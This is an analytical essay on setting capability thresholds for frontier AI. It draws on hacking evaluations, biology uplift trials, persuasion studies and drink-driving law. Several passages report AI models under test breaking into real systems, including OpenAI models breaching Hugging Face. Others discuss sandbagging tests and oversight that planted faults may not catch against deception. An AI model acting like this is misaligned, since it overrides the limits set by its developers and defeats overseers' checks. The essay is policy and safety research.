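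A cutoff based on human performance is reasonable here because people are part of the safeguard. In the chess and fraud cases, whether the system outperforms people doesn't directly affect the harm.

But checking need not fail at the same point that a system surpasses people. Checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a finished one is correct, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. Reviewers may also have good tools, including other AI systems. In these cases, oversight could remain effective well past human level. It could also fail much earlier if a system of ordinary ability produced more work than anyone had time to read.

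The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between verifiable and open-ended tasks also matters for oversight. Where answers are easy to verify, people can supervise a system that is far better than they are. In open-ended work, such as deciding whether a research plan is sound, they must rely on their own judgement, and they may not notice when it stops being good enough.

A developer could test directly whether oversight still works by planting known faults in a system's work and counting how many the reviewers find. OpenAI's proposal to make its first limit depend on whether people can still monitor models is closer to this kind of test than to a comparison of models' abilities with people's. Missed faults would be clear evidence that oversight was failing, but a good result would not be conclusive, because planted faults might be easier to spot than a very capable system's own mistakes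 or deceptions.

### From tolerable harm to a cutoff

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company start with a tolerable level of risk and derive a capability threshold from it, using risk models that describe how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm.

In an invented example, attackers attempt a ten-step attack 20 times a year, and society has decided to tolerate one success a year. The chance of success per attempt must then stay below 0.05. Since 0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05, the company should set its threshold at a per-step success rate of 0.74 or lower.

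This threshold is fairly robust because the curve is steep. If the company had underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the right threshold would have been 0.59. If the chance of success had been proportional to the score, the same mistake would have moved the threshold by a factor of ten. A company that is sure the curve is steep can therefore set a useful cutoff even if its other estimates are rough.

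Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk lets companies express different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about another. They also argue that setting a tolerable level in advance makes it harder to accept whatever risk a new model turns out to pose. They recommend measuring the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

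They also acknowledge that there is little data on past incidents, so most estimates have to come from risk models and expert judgement, and that a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to split an attack into stages and have different assessors estimate each, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. For now, they say, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust its risk estimates might keep a capability threshold that contradicts them.

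Deciding how much harm to tolerate may be harder than estimating it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. In the ten-step example, making the tolerance 100,000 times stricter would lower the threshold from 0.74 to 0.23. Better tests can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values. Koessler and colleagues think that companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds, but that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set them.

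## Evidence on whether crossing a cutoff changed harm

When a regulator derives a cutoff from the level of harm it will tolerate, it predicts that models above the cutoff will do more harm than models below it. Several models crossed published or proposed cutoffs in 2025 and 2026, so people can begin to check this prediction. The best evidence is on hacking, where there are tests, estimates and some real incidents. There are also trials of what novices can do in biology with a model's help, and very large experiments on persuasion, but these measure ability and opinion, which are only indirect measures of harm.

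### Steps and completions

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built the simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took over in April 2026. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to control all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

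| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (first version tested) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anterola and colleagues list those six completions beside the first version's average of 22 steps. Combining results from different versions makes the contrast between the two measures look sharper than it was in any single set of runs.

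The average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose from 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, while full completions stayed at zero and then jumped to three. All-or-nothing scoring tends to produce such jumps. One can estimate how much of this jump the scoring explains by assuming that all the steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Those averages would then correspond to completion rates of about 8, 22 and 46 per cent, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts, and had a 9 per cent chance of finishing none.

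The real results are therefore a little more abrupt than the scoring alone would make them, probably because some steps are much harder than others and models get stuck at the same places. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports, for example, that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

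Ten attempts are also very few. With two completions, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.5's true success rate runs from 3 to 56 per cent. AISI later reported three completions in ten for GPT-5.5. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and managed two completions between them, one model would get both almost half the time, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, judging by completions alone. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between none and six only about 1 per cent of the time. Models clearly got better at this between February and April, but we can't tell from these runs which model was the first able to finish.

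The zero scores may also be misleading. AISI gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex the full 100 million tokens in only five attempts each, and stopped the rest at ten million. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45 per cent. The token limit matters because raising it from ten million to 100 million improved some models' progress by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

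In February 2026, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3 Codex, its first deployed model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The model got about as far through the simulation as Opus 4.5 had three months before, and not as far as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month without any cyber threshold. The High label changed OpenAI's precautions, but the model's performance on this test did not set it apart from its contemporaries.

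AISI limits its conclusions because the simulation has no defenders watching the network and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had got it inside, and that its chances against well-defended ones are unknown. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that simpler settings in general are no longer demanding enough for models, and that tests now need human defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

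### Was Mythos a break?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that its hacking ability was a leap. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this against all the public evidence. It combined about 15 tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

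Seven months is a lot in this field, but a model on the old trend would still have reached the same level around November 2026. A cutoff just below Mythos Preview would therefore have marked an ability that was coming soon anyway. AISI found a similar pattern. In February it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off, partly because Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

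Epoch AI judged the advance in finding flaws to be unclear. Across 21 large organisations, records of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that wanted to secure their software, and so much extra searching might have turned up many of the same flaws with older models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

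That surge is the largest real-world change that anyone has linked to Mythos Preview, and it came from defenders. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once its owner fixes it, so crossing the cutoff may have reduced harm in the short run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this view of the strongest models generally, and says the likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to them.

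### Incidents on both sides of the line

Serious misuse began before a model could finish the simulation. Well before April 2026, the criminal mentioned above used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations, and a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors used Claude to run most of an intrusion campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks, calls the intrusion campaign the first publicly known case of its kind. According to TechInformed's summary, the International AI Safety Report still held in early 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. The earlier attacks were possible because people did the parts that the models couldn't.

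Cases from after the cutoff look much the same. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes one reported by Google's threat researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into a company's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The speed is alarming, but nothing in the account links it to a model above any particular threshold.

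A handful of cases that companies chose to publish can't show whether attacks became more common or more damaging after April. If attacks didn't, one possible explanation is that restricted access kept the new ability away from attackers, which would mean that the cutoff was in a useful place and the precautions worked. Another is that most attackers were held back by something other than the inability to complete a long intrusion without help, which would mean that the cutoff was in the wrong place.

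Downloadable models may help to separate the two, since nobody can restrict who uses them. AISI found that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got about as far through the 32-step attack as Opus 4.5. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will repeat such a large jump. Price would not hold attackers back for long. AISI estimated that one full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker downloadable model.

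### The 68-billion-dollar estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime if anyone could use it through its developer's servers. Incident reports can't provide this figure, so the team calculated it by applying their expected-harm formula to ten types of attack, with and without AI.

The result depends heavily on the inputs Anterola and colleagues used. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then decided how to divide that total among the ten types of attack and how much AI would add to each. All the dollar figures scale with the starting total, so the same method gives about $14 billion at the low end of the interval and about $136 billion at the high end. They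 say that these inputs are their own assumptions, chosen for illustration, and that better data should replace them.

About 73 per cent of the total, or $49.65 billion, comes from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and fraudulent business emails. This undermines any link between the dollar figure and the 32-step attack, because a fraudster who sends fake invoices doesn't need a model that can take over a network, and older models write good emails. Most of the estimated harm would therefore build up well before a model completed the simulation. To show that harm jumps at that point, someone would have to run the same calculation for Opus 4.6 and compare the results. Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar figure, and say the threshold would stand even if the figure changed.

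The estimate also sets AI-assisted defence at zero, although defenders use AI most in spam filtering and fraud detection. Anterola and colleagues calculated that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the low-skill harm, and to $30.7 billion if it cancelled three-quarters. If it cancelled all of the low-skill harm, $18.25 billion would remain. That is still far more than the $1 billion in Californian law, but the law's figure refers to a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of mostly small ones.

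Even if the estimate is right, an increase of this size might not show up in the best-known statistics. It would raise total cybercrime by about 14 per cent, much less than the uncertainty in the $500 billion figure. Reported losses are easier to count but very incomplete. Victims reported $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about $4 billion more than the year before. A 14 per cent rise in reported losses would be $2.3 billion, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary year's growth.

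### The level assigned before Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) attributes the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release and has since deactivated.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. According to its system card, the model could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but in testing it couldn't carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI did not give a level for the prototype in its account of the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical, was not involved in the incident.

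One intrusion by several models working together doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, which requires an ability to attack many well-defended systems. When OpenAI announced the model, it cautioned that thresholds based on benchmarks miss some of the ways people might use a model or link it to other software. It is also not obvious how a level assigned to each model separately could account for models that work together.

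The incident is stronger evidence against the safeguard rules OpenAI attached to the cutoff than against the cutoff itself. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the protections that its released models carry. The harm therefore happened inside the company, with at least one model that the framework did not yet treat as dangerous to develop. Epoch AI argues that the ability was unsurprising because several independent tests had already shown that such models could find new flaws and chain them into an attack. OpenAI's rule for turning such results into precautions took effect too late.

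Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its framework and will introduce safeguards earlier in development. It also reports that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. So this kind of harm occurred both at OpenAI, which had a cyber threshold, and at Anthropic, which did not.

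### Virologists and novices

The best-known comparison of AI models with experts in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities, with internet access allowed. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts. By that measure, o3 was close to superhuman at virology in the spring of 2025.

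Whether this makes an amateur dangerous is something only trials with amateurs can show, and three of them give very different answers.

| Trial | Participants | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups writing a plan | 63% average score | 25% average score |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Novices working at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |
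| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% completed the core tasks |

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 was unusual in having thresholds to compare the result with. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if a model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied them by five or more. Opus 4 multiplied them by about 2.5. But Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points for each average score, with and without the model. If the two averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below either threshold. This helps explain why Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards without concluding that the model needed them.

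The computer-based trial is the strongest evidence that models help novices on knowledge tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement was 2.6 to 6.9 times. On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, novices with a model did better than experts with only the internet. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of them.

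Most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to use either leading models of mid-2025 or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a doubling of success on a typical task, but not with a fivefold gain.

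The best trial of hands-on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, between Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold and OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High. It found little or no effect. The companies were being cautious, and with results this uncertain they had reason to be. But a rank above 94 per cent of virologists was a very poor guide to what a novice could do at a bench, probably because knowledge wasn't the main thing the novices lacked.

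Later models may help more, and the trial's results don't cover people with some laboratory training. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too limited to propose any numerical threshold, partly because existing tests focus on the stages where the obstacle is information and largely neglect the practical stages. Two models with the same score against virologists could also give an attacker quite different amounts of help, because their safeguards can differ. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

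### Persuasion has no obvious step

A human-level cutoff seems most natural for persuasion, since people already persuade one another and researchers can compare them with AI models directly. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards particular answers, some of them wrong. Human persuaders, who earned a bonus for success, succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 68 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was therefore superhuman compared with paid online volunteers, but it may not be compared with skilled persuaders such as good salespeople.

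A small change in the set-up can make a model more persuasive than a person without changing its underlying ability. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran online debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person.

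Neither experiment can show whether effects jump at human level, because each tested a single model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful source on how the effects change as models become more capable. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to the average change in opinion. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

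In these results, persuasiveness appears to rise gradually with scale, with no sudden jump where models overtake people, and developers or users can change it substantially without a larger model. The results are also weak evidence about harm. Participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get people to listen first, and a change of a few points on a survey may not last or affect how anyone votes. As with mass fraud, much of the danger would come from reaching many people, which a test of persuasiveness in a single conversation doesn't measure.

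### The missing comparison

Data on damage from models on both sides of a cutoff would settle the matter. Hacking is the area closest to having such data, because the release dates are known. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company deployed its first High model in February 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra, its first at Critical, on 3 September. In principle, someone could compare attacks before and after each date.

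A comparison of attacks before and after September would be hard to interpret. OpenAI strengthened its protections when it released Astra, so any change would reflect both the model and its new safeguards. If attacks stayed level, that would be equally consistent with a harmless model and with a dangerous one behind good safeguards. Other companies were also releasing models in the same months, and defenders were using AI to fix flaws faster. Victims often discover an intrusion late or never report it.

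The effect of crossing an AI threshold is harder to measure than the effect of passing an exam. When thousands of people take an exam, researchers can compare the later lives of those who just passed and those who just failed, because the two groups are nearly alike in ability. Only a few AI models near any threshold appear each year, and they differ in price, safeguards and users as well as ability.

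Better incident records would help, and Anterola and colleagues hope the reporting required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 will supply them. To help judge a cutoff, a report would have to identify the model and version, the safeguards in force and the part of the attack the model carried out. Failed attempts would also have to be reported, because without them nobody can tell a higher success rate from an increase in the number of people trying.

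Experiments could fill some of the gap sooner because they don't require harm to occur first. A research group could give the same laboratory tasks to several groups of novices at once, each with a model from a different year, including one from well before models crossed the companies' biological thresholds and one from well after. If success rose by a similar amount with each model, the thresholds would not mark any unusual change in what novices could do. If it jumped between two models, developers would have their first direct evidence of where to set a threshold.

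## Whether an arbitrary line is still worth having

Nobody has found such a jump yet, so developers have to set their cutoffs without knowing how risk rises with capability. Critics call cutoffs like these arbitrary, which can mean three things. A cutoff is underdetermined if the facts don't single it out. For example, the facts about teenagers rule out a voting age of 5 or 40 but don't favour 18 over 17 or 19. A cutoff is unexplained if the people who chose it gave no reasons, as with the 90th percentile at which Google DeepMind's "expert" level begins. A cutoff is irrelevant if its scale has nothing to do with the harm, as a cap on chess ratings would be for cyberattacks.

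A cutoff meant to limit risk fails only if it has no bearing on that risk. An unexplained number may still be sensible, although outsiders will find it hard to defend or improve. In the dispute over exam pass marks, Glass argued in effect that they were underdetermined, and Popham and Hambleton replied that they needn't be unexplained, so both sides can be right.

Underdetermined cutoffs are a practical case of an old puzzle about vague terms, such as "heap" or "dangerous model." One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that reasoning leads to the conclusion that a million grains aren't a heap either. Some philosophers answer that one particular grain does make the difference, though nobody can know which. Others think that some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps, or that being a heap is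 a matter of degree. None of these answers determines where a regulator should draw a line, but a regulator can pick a number between the clear cases.

### The drink-driving limit

The best-studied line of this kind is the legal alcohol limit for drivers, which in most of the United States is 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016) measured how the chance of a crash changes with alcohol level. For 20 months, researchers took breath samples from drivers at the scenes of crashes in Virginia Beach, Virginia. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time and tested drivers heading in the same direction. They sampled 3,353 drivers who had crashed and 6,868 who had not. After adjusting for age and gender, they estimated these risks.

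| Alcohol level | Crash risk (sober driver = 1) | Increase over a level 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.06 | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.07 | 3.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.08 | 3.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 | 4.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 5.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 12.18 | 1.62 |

Each extra 0.01 in a driver's blood alcohol level adds slightly more risk than the one before, and the risk doesn't jump at the legal limit of 0.08. Going from 0.07 to 0.08 makes it illegal to drive, but it adds less risk than going from 0.08 to 0.09.

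The curve is smooth partly because the researchers fitted a smooth curve. Only 41 of the drivers they tested were between 0.05 and 0.08, and 18 of those had crashed. A rough calculation from these counts puts the risk in that range at about 1.6 times a sober driver's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 3.0, so the counts alone can't show whether there is a small jump at the limit. But the curve closely resembles the one from an earlier study, and there is no obvious biological reason for a jump.

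The limit is still useful because, above the lowest levels, less alcohol means less risk. Someone who would have driven at 0.10 but stops drinking at 0.07 to stay legal cuts their risk by 43 per cent. A limit of 0.079 or 0.081 would have reduced their risk about as much. An arbitrary limit on a continuous scale can therefore reduce harm, provided the scale tracks harm.

The same study also provides a possible example of an irrelevant line. Drivers with THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, in their bodies were 1.25 times as likely to crash as drug-free drivers. Adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol reduced the figure to 1.00, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.22. On these results, a ban on driving with any detectable THC would mostly pick out younger drivers. Lacey and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it is safe to drive while impaired by drugs, since they tested for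 the presence of THC and not the amount.

### Two places that lowered the limit

On 30 December 2018, Utah became the first US state to cut its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) found that fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 per cent in Utah between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6 per cent in the rest of the country. Neighbouring Arizona, Colorado and Nevada also improved less than Utah.

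The law probably didn't achieve this just by deterring people from driving at levels between 0.05 and 0.08. In Virginia Beach, drivers in that range made up 0.5 per cent of those who crashed. Their share of fatal crashes may well be higher, but hardly high enough to explain Utah's fall. Police in Utah also made about as many drink-driving arrests in 2019 as in earlier years. In the 21 months before the new limit took effect, crashes involving drivers above 0.15, who were breaking the law under either limit, were already 24 per cent below the level projected from earlier trends.

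One explanation is that the publicity made people more careful about drinking and driving in general. In a state survey, 22 per cent of drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging a way home. Another is that deaths were low in 2019 by chance. Figures from the Utah Legislature show 48 alcohol-related road deaths in 2018, 27 in 2019, 48 in 2020 and 61 in 2021, though the pandemic makes the last two years hard to compare.

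Scotland made the same cut in December 2014, while England and Wales kept the old limit. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018) used the difference as a natural experiment. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Driving the limit down* (2018), it found no significant change in Scotland's accident rate, though the rate rose by 7 per cent relative to England and Wales. NIHR Evidence's *A lower drink drive limit in Scotland* explains that the researchers mainly blamed poor enforcement and too little publicity. University of Bath research, described in Police Professional's *Stricter drink-drive limit has 'no effect' in reducing accidents*, found that the police carried out no more breath tests after the change than before.

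In both places, how people acted on the limit seems to have mattered more than the number they chose. An AI company could likewise choose an excellent threshold and gain nothing from it if nobody ran the tests properly or the safeguards were weak.

### Why fix a line in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a ban on driving with a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, from standards, such as a ban on driving dangerously. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing, in that lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules typically take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to act on a rule than on a standard if they can easily find out what the rule requires.

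Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and one unit each time somebody applies it, while a standard takes ten units to write and ten each time. The rule takes less work overall if people apply it more than ten times. People make so many car journeys that a numerical alcohol limit for drivers is clearly worth writing. Developers release only a few leading AI models each year, so standards are the better choice for AI if work is the only consideration.

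Pressure to release a model matters as well as cost. The company itself interprets a threshold such as "significant help", after it has paid to build a model and while it hopes to release it. A rule fixed in advance commits the company before it faces that pressure.

Fixed lines are also easier for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on whether it stated its risk tolerance in terms others could verify. But a number doesn't always make a threshold easy to check. Jackson and colleagues quote a threshold from the AI company Magic that a model reaches if it makes finding new software flaws, or breaking critical infrastructure, at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Checking that requires knowing what this work costs attackers now.

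Competing companies also need a shared line. Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are vague or impossible to compare, a company can weaken its own while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, who then feel pressure to weaken theirs. A common minimum reduces that pressure even if it isn't in exactly the right place.

Companies still have to agree on a number, and Anterola and colleagues try to make that easier by setting the threshold at the first completion of a simulated network attack. If a regulator proposed stronger safeguards for models that complete the attack more than 5 per cent of the time, a company could ask why the figure wasn't 6, and no answer would be conclusive. It is harder to deny that the first model to complete the attack differs from all those before it. Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI and AISI independently treated the first completions as a meaningful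 threshold. This is weak support, because OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High although it never completed the attack.

Someone still has to choose a number, because a model's chance of succeeding at least once depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed therefore determine how capable a model can be before it is likely to cross the line. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix both beforehand. The proposal is still an improvement, because companies may find it easier to agree on a test procedure than on a tolerable success rate.

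A line at zero also works only once for each test. Some models can now complete the simulated attack, so the next line needs either a percentage or a harder test. Anterola and colleagues choose harder tests, with separate lines for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems. They note that teams of AI agents have already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which puts AI past the first line for that kind of software.

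### How people get round a line

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Unlike students who try to score above their ability, a developer near a danger threshold has a reason to want its model to score below its ability. The developer could give the model weaker tools or less time, or train it to fail the test's specific tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Kaplan's worry about companies manipulating pretraining loss is an example of this problem.

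Breath tests largely avoid the problem because the ordinary ways to get a lower reading, drinking less or waiting longer, also make the driver safer. This suggests asking of any AI threshold whether the easiest way to get under it would also make the model less dangerous. Removing dangerous biology from the training data might reduce the danger, but running the test with fewer attempts would only lower the score.

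A threshold can also encourage people to stay just below it. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and economists have found that unusually many firms stop at 49. AI developers could likewise keep computation or test scores just below a threshold.

Drivers who stop drinking at a blood alcohol level of 0.07 because of the legal limit are doing what lawmakers wanted, so staying just below a threshold isn't always a failure. It is more worrying when AI models that are each below a threshold exceed it in combination. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone.

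Companies can also move a threshold when they reach it. Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold after its models had arguably met the old wording. Utah's legislature also moved its drunk-driving limit, but it did so after public debate, gave drivers 21 months' notice and made the rule stricter. Thresholds need to be movable because tests and threats change, but it is dangerous to let the company that is about to cross one decide where it goes next.

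### One more grain

A line can also allow more risk over time without anyone rewriting it, if it limits only the risk a new model adds to that of models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), calls those existing models a "post-AI" baseline, in contrast to a "pre-AI" baseline such as the technology of 2023. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look acceptably safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, just as one more grain never seems to matter in the puzzle of the heap.

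Suppose a rule allows each new model to increase the existing risk by up to 5 per cent. If each one added the full 5 per cent, the risk would double after 15 releases and be more than ten times as high after 48. Six companies that each released four models a year would reach 48 releases in two years without breaking the rule.

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found at least six companies whose frameworks seemed to allow comparison with competitors' models. The clauses allowing this had grown broader. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, though it promised to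 stay more protective than the rival and to announce any change.

To rely on such a clause, a company must know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. Some risks, such as harmful advice to people in distress, also grow with the number of users, whatever other companies do. And because several companies have such clauses, a single careless release could lead many of them to lower their safeguards at once.

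Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* especially criticizes developers for judging each downloadable model against their previous one, a practice it calls "a slippery slope".

Comparing new systems with existing ones can work well in other fields. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under that rule, the baseline can only move towards safety. A new railway signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model joins the models people already use, so its risk adds to theirs.

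Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also measure each model against both baselines, which would show how much risk the latest model adds and how much total risk has grown since 2023.

### Grades and arguments

One alternative to a single line is to increase safeguards in stages. If crossing a score of 70 triggers every safeguard at once, a model that scores 71 gets all of them and a model that scores 69 gets none. If a fifth of the safeguards start at each of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, the two models differ by only one stage, so a small measurement error matters less. A developer also gains less by moving any one of the lines.

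But someone has to justify five lines instead of one, and more models will be close to at least one of them. Some safeguards also can't be divided into five steps. For example, a company can't usefully release a fifth of a model's parameters for download and keep the rest secure.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes continually updating an estimate of a system's risk as it operates, and setting a budget for how much risk each component may contribute. Continual updating would catch changes that a single test before release would miss, such as a new use for an old model. However, a budget is still a line, and the estimates depend on watching the system at work, so they may come too late if the first clear sign of danger is a disaster.

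Another alternative is to drop fixed lines and require a developer to argue, for each model, that it is safe enough to use in a particular way. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. A safety case can use evidence that no fixed test would cover, including how a model might work with other models.

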